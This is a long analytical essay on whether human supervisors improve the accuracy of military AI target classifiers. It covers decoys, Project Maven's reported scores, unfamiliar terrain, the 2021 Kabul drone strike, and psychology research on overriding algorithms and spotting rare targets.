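Defenders may shoot at a decoy even when they strongly suspect it is one. Suppose an armed drone that gets through does $2 million of damage and an interceptor costs $500,000. Firing then makes sense whenever the chance that the drone is armed exceeds 25 per cent. If half of a swarm is armed and the defender can't tell which half, the right decision is to shoot at every drone, so the decoys use up interceptors even though the defender knows the odds.

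Ukraine responded partly by using cheaper interceptors. Its Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, compared with several hundred thousand dollars or more for a Western missile. In the same example, using a Sting lowers the threshold for firing to about 0.1 per cent, so identifying the drone hardly matters. This works because decoys and armed drones have nobody aboard. An army can't fire on unidentified trucks in the same way, because some have civilians inside.

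### Where errors overlap and where they need not

In the extreme case, a dummy launcher produces exactly the same picture as a real one. A supervisor relying on that picture will reject dummies and real launchers at the same rate, so d′ is zero and the catch rate equals the false override rate. If 30 of 100 objects that the classifier labelled "launcher" are dummies, a supervisor who rejects half of the 100 will reject 15 dummies and 35 real launchers. The number of errors rises from 30 to 50.

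Rejecting everything reduces errors when most of the objects are dummies. If 80 of the 100 are dummies, it leaves 20 errors instead of 80. In 1991, a supervisor who knew how poor the claims were could have improved the results by refusing to approve most of them. That knowledge comes from investigating earlier strikes rather than from studying the screen more closely, and a commander could just as easily make it a rule in the software.

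Most decoys are imperfect, and the outcome depends on whether the flaws show up in the data the supervisor sees. From medium altitude, a wooden tank and a steel one can look alike to both a pilot and a classifier, so the two make almost all the same errors. From a drone hovering 50 metres away, a person can see planks and plastic sheeting, while a classifier trained only on real vehicles may well label the decoy a tank. Close views like this probably give supervisors their best chance against decoys, although, as with the striped trucks, their advantage over the classifier lasts only until engineers retrain it.

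A supervisor can also do better by using a source that the classifier lacks. In the earlier example of 100 objects, 80 of them dummies, radio intercepts might come from half of the real launchers but only 5 per cent of the dummies. If the supervisor approves attacks only on objects with intercepts, 10 launchers and 4 dummies will be attacked. The other 10 launchers escape, so there are 14 errors instead of 80. The catch rate is 95 per cent, but the false override rate is 50 per cent, which an army would accept only in some situations. The improvement comes from the intercepts, and software that received them could follow the same rule.

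Looking again later is easier than finding a new source of information, but it works badly for some targets. A dummy launcher will still be there after ten minutes, while a real one may be five miles away, so a supervisor who waits may learn that it was real only after it has gone. Parked aircraft and dug-in tanks stay put for days, so waiting is much less likely to lose them. But the supervisor also learns less from a second look, because a real tank that hasn't moved looks as suspicious as a dummy.

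An enemy can also falsify the other sources. Maurin describes a night in January 2025 near Pokrovsk when his unit did not know whether Russian soldiers had taken a trench that Ukrainian troops were due to occupy the next day. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker, apparently with a prisoner, to search the trench. The Russians had gone to check the false call in person, as a careful supervisor should, and in doing so revealed that they held the position.

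## People and classifiers in unfamiliar theatres and weather

Classifiers also fail when the terrain, weather or vehicles are unfamiliar, even if no enemy has tried to fool them. If people lose less accuracy than software in these conditions, a supervisor is useful even against an enemy that uses no decoys. Testing this requires measuring the accuracy of both the person and the classifier in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. At most three of these four figures are public for the best-known American system.

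### Maven's scores

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software search drone video. It grew into Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that puts satellite pictures, drone video, radar and other data on one map and marks possible targets for people to review. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter summary of a February 2024 Bloomberg story, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Military Times, citing the same story, adds that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

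The reported scores don't include the analysts' accuracy in bad weather, so they don't show how much a supervisor would help. If Maven is right about 30 of 100 snowy pictures, a supervisor who ignored it and was right about 70 would cut the errors from 70 to 30, but one who was right about 35 would cut them only to 65. Neither account gives the number of pictures, the sensors or the time the analysts had, or makes clear whether analysts and software were tested on the same pictures.

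It is also unclear what "correctly identified" means. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that an early Maven algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after its first combat trials began. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on the project, says that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. The claims concern different deployments, but both could be true of the same software. If 100 vehicles pass and a program marks 80 of them, along with 90 rocks and shadows, it finds 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 53 per cent of its marks are wrong.

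The book's author, Katrina Manson, covers military technology for Bloomberg. She told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no human baseline to compare them with. The team also thought comparing software with analysts was unfair, since software can search far more ground and pass what it finds to a person to check. An analyst who recognises 84 per cent of the tanks in 50 pictures a day will find fewer than a program that recognises 60 per cent in 5,000. Software sometimes also detects more in a single picture. Kraus reports that during a live American raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

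Maven's 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for humans, is hard to reconcile with one team member's remark to Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

### From desert to jungle to snow

Maven's first training videos came mostly from drones over the Middle East. Manson reports that the algorithms did much worse when American forces used them elsewhere. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise tanks, tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, or pick out objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent.

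The scores recovered after the team gathered new satellite pictures, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the algorithms on them. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that some of this retraining happened overnight. The whole repair took longer. Russia invaded in late February, and Kraus says the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine by May.

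Analysts worked alongside the software throughout, and they had to recognise the Russian tanks in the new pictures before the algorithms could learn from them. This is probably the best evidence that people cope better at first. But nobody has published how accurately those analysts identified tanks in the snow. Like everyone else, they also knew a Russian column was heading for Kyiv, which made a row of dark shapes on that road much easier to interpret.

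Recognition problems have lasted longer at sea. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and in 2025 officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, at least some of the time. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still well short of what anyone would want. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she says that ocean spray on the lens of a small drone boat could make the algorithm lose track of a ship. A person watching the same feed would presumably wait for the lens to clear and expect the destroyer to be roughly where it was. Software that keeps a running estimate of each ship's position can do the same, so this failure may reflect the drone boat's design as much as the limits of machine vision.

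Newer scores for Maven are hard to find, and Military Times was still using the 2024 numbers in March 2026. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, proposed measuring a year by "how quickly you're running inference" and reported that the delay in producing detections had fallen by 80 per cent. Both are measures of speed. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the army developed Maven, omits details of the system because it is in operational use. Testing may also have become scarcer, since the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its department-wide efforts to test and evaluate major weapons.

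Whitworth also described a system that trains new image-recognition models in the field in hours or days, a job that used to take months. If it works that quickly in combat, people will keep their advantage in a new theatre for much less time. His claim rests on demonstrations with army units, and somebody must still collect and label pictures of the new equipment before training can start.

### A new angle and a covered vehicle

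A classifier can fail even in a familiar theatre. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recognition program that did well under perfect conditions. According to the Defense One story *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time but 90 per cent confident. An operator who trusted that confidence would have expected 10 errors in 100 identifications and got about 75.

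Simpson blamed the training data, which fits the earlier account of how confidence scores work. His test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so it can't show which change hurt performance. It also included no analysts. Most people who know what a missile looks like from the side could probably guess its shape from above, because they know it is a long cylinder and can picture it from another angle. But a radar image taken from above looks little like a photograph, and analysts need training to read one.

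Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting "allows us to capture less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. His company builds and deploys such systems, but he did not describe a test behind this estimate or say how many of the same vehicles his human operators find. Netting over a gun hides it from them too. He expects autonomous targeting to work in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open. His company leaves the command to strike to an operator, to keep civilians from being hit.

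Manson told Bateman that American attempts to put target recognition on the drone itself have also "not been successful" so far.

### Laboratory comparisons from 2018 to 2026

Battlefield reports almost never give the human score. Laboratory experiments do, because researchers can show the same pictures to both.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) compared people with three leading classifiers of the time on photographs degraded by, for example, added noise or lower contrast. As the pictures got worse, people identified them much more accurately than the classifiers did. A classifier trained on one kind of distortion overtook people on that kind but remained poor on others, even on a second type of noise that looked much like the first.

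A year later Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a set of photographs that tests how classifiers handle changes in viewpoint and setting rather than picture quality. They had people photograph household objects at home, at odd angles and in odd places. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on standard test photographs. Because the pictures were sharp and the objects ordinary, this experiment is the closest of the early ones to Simpson's missile.

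The lead people had over classifiers in 2018 was shrinking by 2021. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos and colleagues found that the best models, trained on far more images, matched or beat people on most of the study's sets of distorted images.

Part of that improvement came from the tests becoming easier for classifiers. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models now train on hundreds of millions of web images, many of them blurred, noisy or badly compressed. Distortions that were new to classifiers in 2018 are therefore no longer new. The training images also include plenty of ordinary weather, such as snow in holiday photographs, but hardly any show snow on a T-72 seen from a drone.

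To test conditions that really were new, Li and colleagues invented six image distortions unlikely to be common on the web. One rebuilds the photograph from small tiles, each an unrelated picture of similar colour. The other five cut the image into bent vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways, scatter stickers over it, scatter geometric shapes over it, and brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion had five strengths. In a dark room, nineteen students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories, such as boat or dog. They completed 11,400 trials in total. The team also tested 58 models on the same kinds of picture.

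| Distortion | Best model compared with best person |
|---|---|
| Mosaic tiles | About equal |
| Shifted strips | About equal |
| Vertical lines | About equal, but people beat every model at the greatest strength |
| Stickers | Model far ahead |
| Geometric shapes | Model far ahead |
| Brightness checkerboard | Model far ahead |

People still beat most of the models on the mosaic and the shifted strips. An army that uses an average classifier, or a small one that fits on a drone's limited hardware, may therefore still get some help from a person when the image is poor. The vision-language models in the test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer questions about images, also did poorly on the distortions. Their makers have since replaced both, and later models are unlikely to be worse.

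The experiment also shows how much accuracy depends on training. One large model scored 99.8 per cent on clean photographs and an average of 57 per cent on the six distortions. After Li and colleagues trained it further on about 336,000 distorted images, that average rose to 88 per cent. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a lack of training on distorted images, and a similar lack of training caused Maven's problems in the snow.

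*DistortBench* (2026) finds a narrower human advantage. It tested people and vision-language models on naming the distortion in a picture rather than the object. People recognised over-smoothing, the waxy look left by software that removes noise, 83 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the average model. They were perfect on blur and rotation but scored only 25 per cent on excessive colour saturation. The human figures come from the majority vote of three people over 256 images, with about ten images or fewer for many distortions. The perfect score on blur was seven out of seven, which someone with 65 per cent accuracy would get about once in 20 attempts. Recognising over-smoothing could make a supervisor wary of a doctored or heavily processed image, but it doesn't identify the vehicle in it.

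So when a familiar object appears in a badly distorted picture, people no longer have a dependable lead in accuracy over the best models. They do still make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with a statistic called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, a person and a model agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong about it. The statistic is 1 if they are wrong about exactly the same pictures and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. It ranged from 0 to 0.4 between people and the various models, about the same as for the older models of 2021.

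If a person and a classifier each identify 80 of 100 pictures correctly, by chance they would both be right or both be wrong on 68. If κ is 0, they share 4 errors, and the person correctly identifies 16 of the 20 pictures that the classifier gets wrong. If κ is 0.4, they share about 10 errors, and the person correctly identifies the other 10 or so. Either way, a supervisor who knows when to overrule the classifier can catch many of its errors.

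Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to a targeting cell. The participants had 2.5 seconds, whereas an analyst may have minutes. More importantly, the researchers removed every picture that required specific cultural knowledge to classify. That was sensible for a study of vision, but cultural knowledge was what analysts lacked in Kabul.

### Eight hours watching a white Toyota

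On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. The strike cell, the team that directed the drone, believed the driver was about to attack the airport, where 13 American service members had just died. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, including seven children.

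The Pentagon defended the strike, then admitted in September that it was a mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, led a further review from outside the chain of command that planned the strike. His investigators interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and found no violation of the law. The full report is classified.

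The cell started from intelligence that someone would use a Toyota Corolla in an attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Said called it "reasonable" to treat Ahmadi's car as suspicious because intelligence connected the car with particular places. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* describes how, over the next eight hours, the people tracking the car came to see the driver's actions as confirming the threat. The Intercept (2021) gives examples from Said's account: Ahmadi picked up a laptop bag, and he drove a Corolla, one of the most common cars in Afghanistan. The cell had no intelligence from people on the ground and was following several vehicles and several threats at once.

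When Said's team reviewed the recording, it found evidence of a child in the video two minutes before the strike. Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes remarks in which he made allowance for the cell, because his investigators had weeks to study the data and the cell had hours.

No classifier mislabelled anything that day. Kraus notes that Maven played no part in the strike, and that a Maven team member later blamed Google's withdrawal from the project, writing that the ten Afghans would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on drone video sooner. That claim may be right about the child, since a detector that marked every person in the frame might have drawn attention to a small figure that busy people overlooked, much as the algorithm found the man in the bushes. It is less convincing about the rest, because a classifier would have correctly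 labelled the car a car and the bag a bag.

The Kabul case is an imperfect example of people working in an unfamiliar place. American forces had been flying drones over Afghanistan for nearly twenty years, so they were used to the view from above, but they did not know one man's working routine and had nobody nearby to explain it. Confirmation bias could also have misled a team watching a car in its home town, though its members would have known from experience that a laptop bag is little reason for suspicion.

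### Why robustness to snow does not help with customs

Li and colleagues describe their distortions as a covariate shift, which changes how often each kind of picture appears, P(X), but not the probability that each label is correct for a given picture, P(Y|X). Snow mostly causes this kind of shift, because snowy pictures become common but a picture of a snow-covered tank is still a picture of a tank. People cope well because they have seen thousands of other things under snow and know which parts it covers.

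Foreign customs can change P(Y|X), the probability of a threat given what the viewer sees. The same video of a man moving a bag between a car and a doorway can be good evidence of a threat in one place and almost none in another. A viewer needs to know how often ordinary people in that place do the same thing. Skill at interpreting blurry images doesn't help, because the picture is already clear enough.

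Some invented figures show how large the error can be. Suppose intelligence gives a 5 per cent chance that a particular car carries a bomb. The analysts think that half of all bombers, but only 4 per cent of ordinary drivers, would collect a bag at a stop. Seeing the driver do so raises their estimate to 40 per cent, and a second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 89 per cent. If 40 per cent of ordinary drivers in that city do each of these things, the true probability is about 6 per cent after the first sign and 8 per cent after the second. Watching for longer makes the analysts surer without making them more accurate, so the eight hours in Kabul may have done more harm than good.

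Foreign vehicles present a different problem, because the viewer may never have learned the right label. According to the Modern War Institute, a one-year-old sees every truck or van as a car, but by three, having seen many more examples, a child may recognise particular makes and models. An analyst who has never seen a certain Chinese missile carrier is in a similar position to the one-year-old. They will probably see at once that it is a large vehicle, even through fog, which a classifier might not manage. But the order to attack depends on whether it carries missiles or timber, and they can't determine that from a general ability to recognise large vehicles.

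Unfamiliar terrain can mislead people about size. Analysts often judge an object's size by the things around it, such as doors, fences and roads. Suppose a vehicle is twice as long as a farm track is wide. An analyst used to tracks 5 metres across will take it for a 10-metre lorry, big enough to carry a launcher. If tracks in that country are 3 metres across, it is a 6-metre van. Software should do better than the person here, because it can calculate the length from the drone's height and the camera's angle without using the track.

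A supervisor's robustness therefore depends on where they have worked before. Ukrainian operators have an advantage that Maven's American analysts lacked in 2022, because they are looking at their own fields and roads and at vehicles they have fought for years. They would probably lose much of that advantage if they did the same job over the Taiwan Strait.

A classifier can also learn its labellers' ignorance of a place. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's managers first used volunteers from the armed services, but their labels were inconsistent, and some scrawled expletives on the images in frustration. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Even careful, well-paid labellers will mislabel a vehicle that none of them knows. If they label a foreign timber lorry as a missile carrier, the classifier will learn to do the same, and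 a supervisor who studied the same pictures will agree with it.

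## Whether supervisors can tell which cases are unusual

A supervisor who knows the country and its vehicles still has to decide which of the classifier's answers to check. When the classifier is nearly always right, most of the answers checked will be correct, and the supervisor can only leave them alone or wrongly overturn them.

### When a second look pays

Call the classifier's error rate e, the supervisor's catch rate c and their false override rate f. As explained earlier, the two together err in

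e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review therefore lowers the error rate only if

ec > (1 − e)f

In other words, the supervisor has to catch more errors than they introduce.

The numbers in this example are invented. The classifier is wrong in 2 per cent of routine cases, and the supervisor catches half of its errors but overturns 3 per cent of its correct answers. In 10,000 routine cases, the supervisor corrects 100 errors and introduces 294, so the error rate rises from 2 to 3.94 per cent. Even a supervisor who caught all 200 errors would raise the error rate if they still introduced 294. The classifier is wrong in half of unusual cases. The supervisor again catches half of the errors but, being less sure of what they see, overturns 20 per cent of the correct answers. In 10,000 unusual cases, they correct 2,500 errors and introduce 1,000, so the error rate falls from 50 to 35 per cent.

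An army would therefore like supervisors to review only the unusual cases. Suppose a supervisor recognises 60 per cent of the unusual cases, mistakes 5 per cent of the routine ones for unusual, and reviews only the cases they judge unusual. The overall error rate then depends on how common unusual cases are.

| Share of cases that are unusual | Classifier alone | Supervisor reviews everything | Supervisor reviews cases they judge unusual |
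|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.48% | 4.25% | 2.49% |
| 10% | 6.80% | 7.05% | 5.99% |
| 50% | 26.0% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

When 1 case in 100 is unusual, reviewing every case nearly doubles the error rate, while selective review barely changes it. Reviewing everything starts to reduce errors when about 11.5 per cent of cases are unusual, and selective review when about 1.1 per cent are. Above about 23 per cent, reviewing everything is better than selective review, because a supervisor who chooses which cases to review misses 40 per cent of those that need attention.

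The low threshold for selective review depends on the supervisor being twelve times as likely to pick out an unusual case as a routine one. If supervisors recognised 30 per cent of the unusual cases and mistook 15 per cent of the routine ones for unusual, the threshold would be about 6 per cent. If they couldn't tell the difference, the threshold would return to 11.5 per cent, however few cases they reviewed. A defender and a sceptic could therefore agree on how good the classifier is and how well people review, and still disagree about whether to have a supervisor.

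Weighting errors by how bad they are would move these thresholds. If attacking the wrong vehicle is more than about three times as bad as letting a real target go, review helps even on routine cases, and the supervisor doesn't need to recognise anything as unusual. In missile defence, wrongly stopping a shot may be the worse error. If it is more than two and a half times as bad as a mistaken shot, review does harm even on the unusual cases.

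The example also assumes that unusual cases appear one at a time among routine ones. Often they come all at once, as when snow falls. If the unusual 1 per cent of cases all came on one snowy day in a hundred, a supervisor could review every case that day and none on the others, and the error rate would be 2.33 per cent. Maven's staff could tell that Ukraine in winter was unlike the Middle East without finding odd pictures one by one. Isolated cases, such as one dummy in a column of real launchers, are harder to spot.

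### The broken leg

Psychologists have argued about this problem since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. In all of the roughly twenty studies done by then, the formula did at least as well as the experts, even though the experts had all the data used in the formula and sometimes more.

Meehl allowed for an exception. A formula may give a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Defenders of human supervision similarly argue that a supervisor can notice a rare fact that the classifier doesn't take into account and that settles the matter. The cardboard box that moved toward DARPA's robot is an example.

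In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed what happens when experts see a statistical formula's answer and may override it. They concluded that experts find too many exceptions, so they override the formula wrongly more often than rightly. They thought experts might do better if they overrode it less often, but said nobody had tested this properly.

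Experts can see too many exceptions even when each one rests on a sensible clue. Suppose a supervisor notices that a "tank" has left no tracks in the mud. Suppose also that tracks are missing for 30 per cent of the objects the classifier wrongly labels tanks and for 2 per cent of real tanks, perhaps because rain has washed them away. Missing tracks are then a good clue, but if the classifier's "tank" labels are right 98 per cent of the time, an object without tracks is still a real tank about 77 per cent of the time, and a supervisor who rejects the label will usually be wrong. If the labels are right only half the time, an object without tracks is wrongly labelled about 94 per cent of the time.

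A supervisor therefore can't judge a clue without some idea of how reliable the classifier is in the conditions at hand. The same problem arises in the earlier example. When 1 per cent of cases are unusual, about nine in ten of the cases the supervisor picks out as unusual are routine.

Meehl's experts had a harder job than a supervisor in one respect, because they were predicting what people would do, while a supervisor can zoom in on an object that is already there. But the experts were trained professionals working in their own field, so inexperience doesn't explain their mistakes.

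### Knowing when to trust oneself

To overrule the classifier correctly, a supervisor also has to know when their own judgment is better. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, tested this with classification tasks in which either a person or an AI could handle each case. The AI was more accurate than the people when each worked alone. The pair outperformed the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to pass to the person, but not when the person chose which cases to give to the AI.

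In the 2019 working paper that preceded the article, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues attributed people's poor delegation to a lack of "metaknowledge", meaning that they could not assess their own abilities correctly. Dislike of the software doesn't seem to have been the cause, since *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* reports that people diligently tried to follow a delegation strategy the researchers gave them and still delegated badly. The AI's results improved even when it worked with people who were poor at the task.

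An invented example shows how that can happen. Out of 100 pictures, 80 are easy for the software and 20 are hard. It gets 70 of the easy ones and 8 of the hard ones right, while a person gets 70 per cent right in both groups. The software alone scores 78 and the person alone 70. If the software hands the person the 20 hard pictures, the pair scores 84. If the person instead chooses 20 pictures that feel manageable, and that feeling is unrelated to which pictures are hard for the software, the pair scores about 76, which is worse than the software alone. The person is equally accurate in both arrangements, so the difference comes from the choice of pictures.

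The arrangement that worked depends on software being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. The Air Force program that General Simpson described stayed confident while it was mostly wrong, so it would have passed very few cases to a supervisor. The experiment also used pictures rather than targets, and it tested whether people knew when they would be wrong, not whether they could spot an unusual case. Still, supervisors who overrate their own judgment will overturn too many correct answers, which fits what Dawes and his colleagues found among experts.

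### Unusual for whom

A case can be unusual for a classifier and look perfectly ordinary to a person. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran what is probably the most direct test of how people work with software on such cases. They used three tasks:

- predicting from a defendant's record whether he or she would break the terms of release before trial
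- predicting from a similar record whether a defendant would reoffend within two years
- working out from a short online biography which of five professions its subject belonged to.

The software learned from only part of each data set. For the pretrial task, it learned from defendants aged 25 or over, so younger ones counted as unfamiliar. For the reoffending task, the cut-off was 26. For the biographies, it learned from texts of at least 281 characters, and shorter ones counted as unfamiliar.

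For each task they recruited 1,296 people through an online marketplace for small jobs, divided them into six groups, and gave each person ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no help. The others had various combinations of the software's answers and explanations, during training or while judging the cases. People who worked without help and the software working alone got these shares right:

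| Task | Familiar cases: people | Familiar cases: software | Unfamiliar cases: people | Unfamiliar cases: software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people using the software did worse than the software alone in every group and every task. On unfamiliar cases the gap shrank, as defenders of supervision would expect, but no group beat the software by a statistically significant margin. Part of the gap shrank because the software got worse, which would happen even if people couldn't tell which cases were unusual.

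A better sign of recognition would be people rejecting the software's wrong answers more often when the case was unfamiliar. This happened in the two tasks about defendants, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at detecting the software's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. That explanation is doubtful because agreement between people and software also fell on unfamiliar defendants in the groups that never saw the software's answers while judging. Those people can't have been detecting mistakes in answers they hadn't seen. Their judgments differed more from the software's answers when the defendants were young.

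In the biography task, people agreed with the software slightly more often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, and they were no better at rejecting its mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short texts gave people too little information, so they may have relied on the software. If so, a supervisor judging a distant vehicle in haze could have the same problem, because the supervisor's own view is poorest in some of the conditions where the classifier most needs correcting.

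They also let people change the details of a case and watch how the software's answer changed. People found this useful, but it did not make them more accurate. People who could do this were more likely to fixate on a defendant's age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the software.

The participants were paid about $11 an hour and had no professional stake in the answers, and on the defendant tasks neither they nor the software did much better than chance on unfamiliar cases. A supervisor looking at clear video has better evidence, but may still not know which cases are unfamiliar to the software. A 24-year-old defendant looks no more unusual than a 26-year-old unless you know what the software was trained on. Similarly, a tank with a steel cage over its turret is familiar to a Ukrainian operator but may be new to a classifier. Supervisors can also make the opposite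 mistake, since a frigate with checkerboards on its sides looks bizarre to anyone, yet the Norwegian classifiers labelled it correctly.

Supervisors therefore can't always tell which cases are unusual for the software by whether something looks odd to them. They need to know what was in the training data. The documentation that ARI wants Congress to require from developers would help if it reached operators in a usable form, such as an on-screen warning that the software was trained on summer pictures taken from above 500 metres. Few people could remember a long list of gaps in the training data while watching a live feed.

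### Rare things go unseen

People also miss things because those things rarely appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools hidden among overlapping, half-transparent photographs. The searchers became very inaccurate when tools seldom appeared. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss at least 40 per cent of targets that appear in 10 per cent of pictures or fewer.

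The effect is most extreme for very rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of the 30 that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The researchers' 2014 paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect*, describes a logarithmic relationship, in which detection falls by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in how often an item appears.

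A supervisor who checks 500 identifications a day, 0.15 per cent of which involve a new type of decoy, will see that decoy about three times in four days. If they did as well as the players, they would recognise it about once in five days. Replacing the 60 per cent in the earlier example with the players' 27 per cent, and changing nothing else, raises the threshold for selective review from 1.1 to 2.3 per cent.

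A supervisor's standing orders make unusual cases harder to spot, because they usually combine a specific task with a vague one, such as "confirm that it is a T-72, and watch for anything odd". *How did I miss that?* is a laboratory study of a similar problem in radiology, where doctors looking for one disease overlook signs of another. Observers searched for particular items and for anything in a broad category. When the broad-category targets were rarer, observers missed 37.5 per cent of them but only 5 per cent of the particular items. The difference disappeared only when the broad-category targets were four times as common as the particular ones. "Anything odd" is about as broad as a category can be, and odd cases will always be the rarer kind in a working system.

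People still seem to miss rare targets more often when they watch video. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed the rarer of two kinds of target more often during a continuous search, and responded to it more slowly when they did see it. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes misses in moving scenes to how much evidence people want before they report something, rather than to giving up the search too early. If so, more time on each picture would help less than one might hope.

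*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to fix this, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to slow down. Detection improved only when they inserted bursts of frequent targets and told searchers whether they had got them right. An army could do much the same by feeding known decoys into a supervisor's queue. But the bursts also raised false alarms, so c and f in the formula would both rise, and the gain could disappear on routine cases.

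In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026), 48 students in a simulated burning building had to remove explosive cylinders from among harmless ones of slightly different width before rescuing a trapped person. In training, an average of either two or six of the 25 cylinders were explosive. The researchers then told the students, truthfully, whether the number would rise, fall or stay about the same. Students who went from six to two still removed too many cylinders, including more harmless ones than students whose number had not changed, whether or not an alarm was sounding and an explosion threatened. Hardly anyone missed the explosives in any condition, but at least one was present every time and a sound confirmed each correct removal, so they were never rare in the way a new decoy is.

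The finding that a truthful briefing did not undo what people had learned from experience carries over to supervisors. A supervisor who moves to a sector with few dummy launchers after months in one full of them may still expect dummies and go on rejecting real launchers, even after being told about the difference. Such expectations can form after only ten targets, according to Tai and colleagues' review of earlier work.

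*Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role* argues that the better an AI performs, the harder it is for people to recognise when it has gone wrong. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but its argument agrees with the experiments on rarity. As engineers remove a classifier's obvious errors, those left are fewer and subtler, so c is likely to fall along with e.

### Cues that draw the eye away

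When a classifier draws a box around a tank, it directs the supervisor's attention there and, by implication, away from everything else. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested this effect for the US Army in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*. Eight civilians and eight Army personnel sat in a room with computer-generated hills on its walls, wore glasses that simulated a helmet display, and searched for land mines and camouflaged tanks and soldiers. An arrow on the display pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, and became a frame once the object came into view.

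On one trial in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device, which the arrow never pointed to. The researchers told everyone that reporting it took priority over everything else, and they drew it with more contrast than the other objects to make it easier to see. People were still more likely to find the objects they expected than the device. The arrow helped them find tanks and mines but drew their attention away from the device. This distraction was smaller when the arrow and frame were fixed to the landscape than when they stayed at one spot on the display.

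The experiment's design probably accounts for some of the loss. People reported only one object per trial, so an arrow that led them quickly to a tank left them less time to come across the device. But a busy supervisor works in much the same way, confirming the object in the box and going on to the next, and may well confirm the tank correctly without noticing the ambulance behind it.

Armies will want such cues anyway, because they make search faster and more accurate. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (2022), Warden, Wickens and colleagues had people wear a headset and find one object among 32 placed around a room. An arrow that always pointed to the right object cut the average search time from 10.2 to 4.9 seconds and the error rate from 18.8 to 7.3 per cent. Reviewing the studies that followed the 1998 experiment, Warden and colleagues describe the disruption to finding small,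 uncued targets as a smaller effect than the benefit of a helmet display over a lower one. That comparison treats all targets as equally important, but an army would care more about missing a nuclear device than about finding a tank two seconds sooner.

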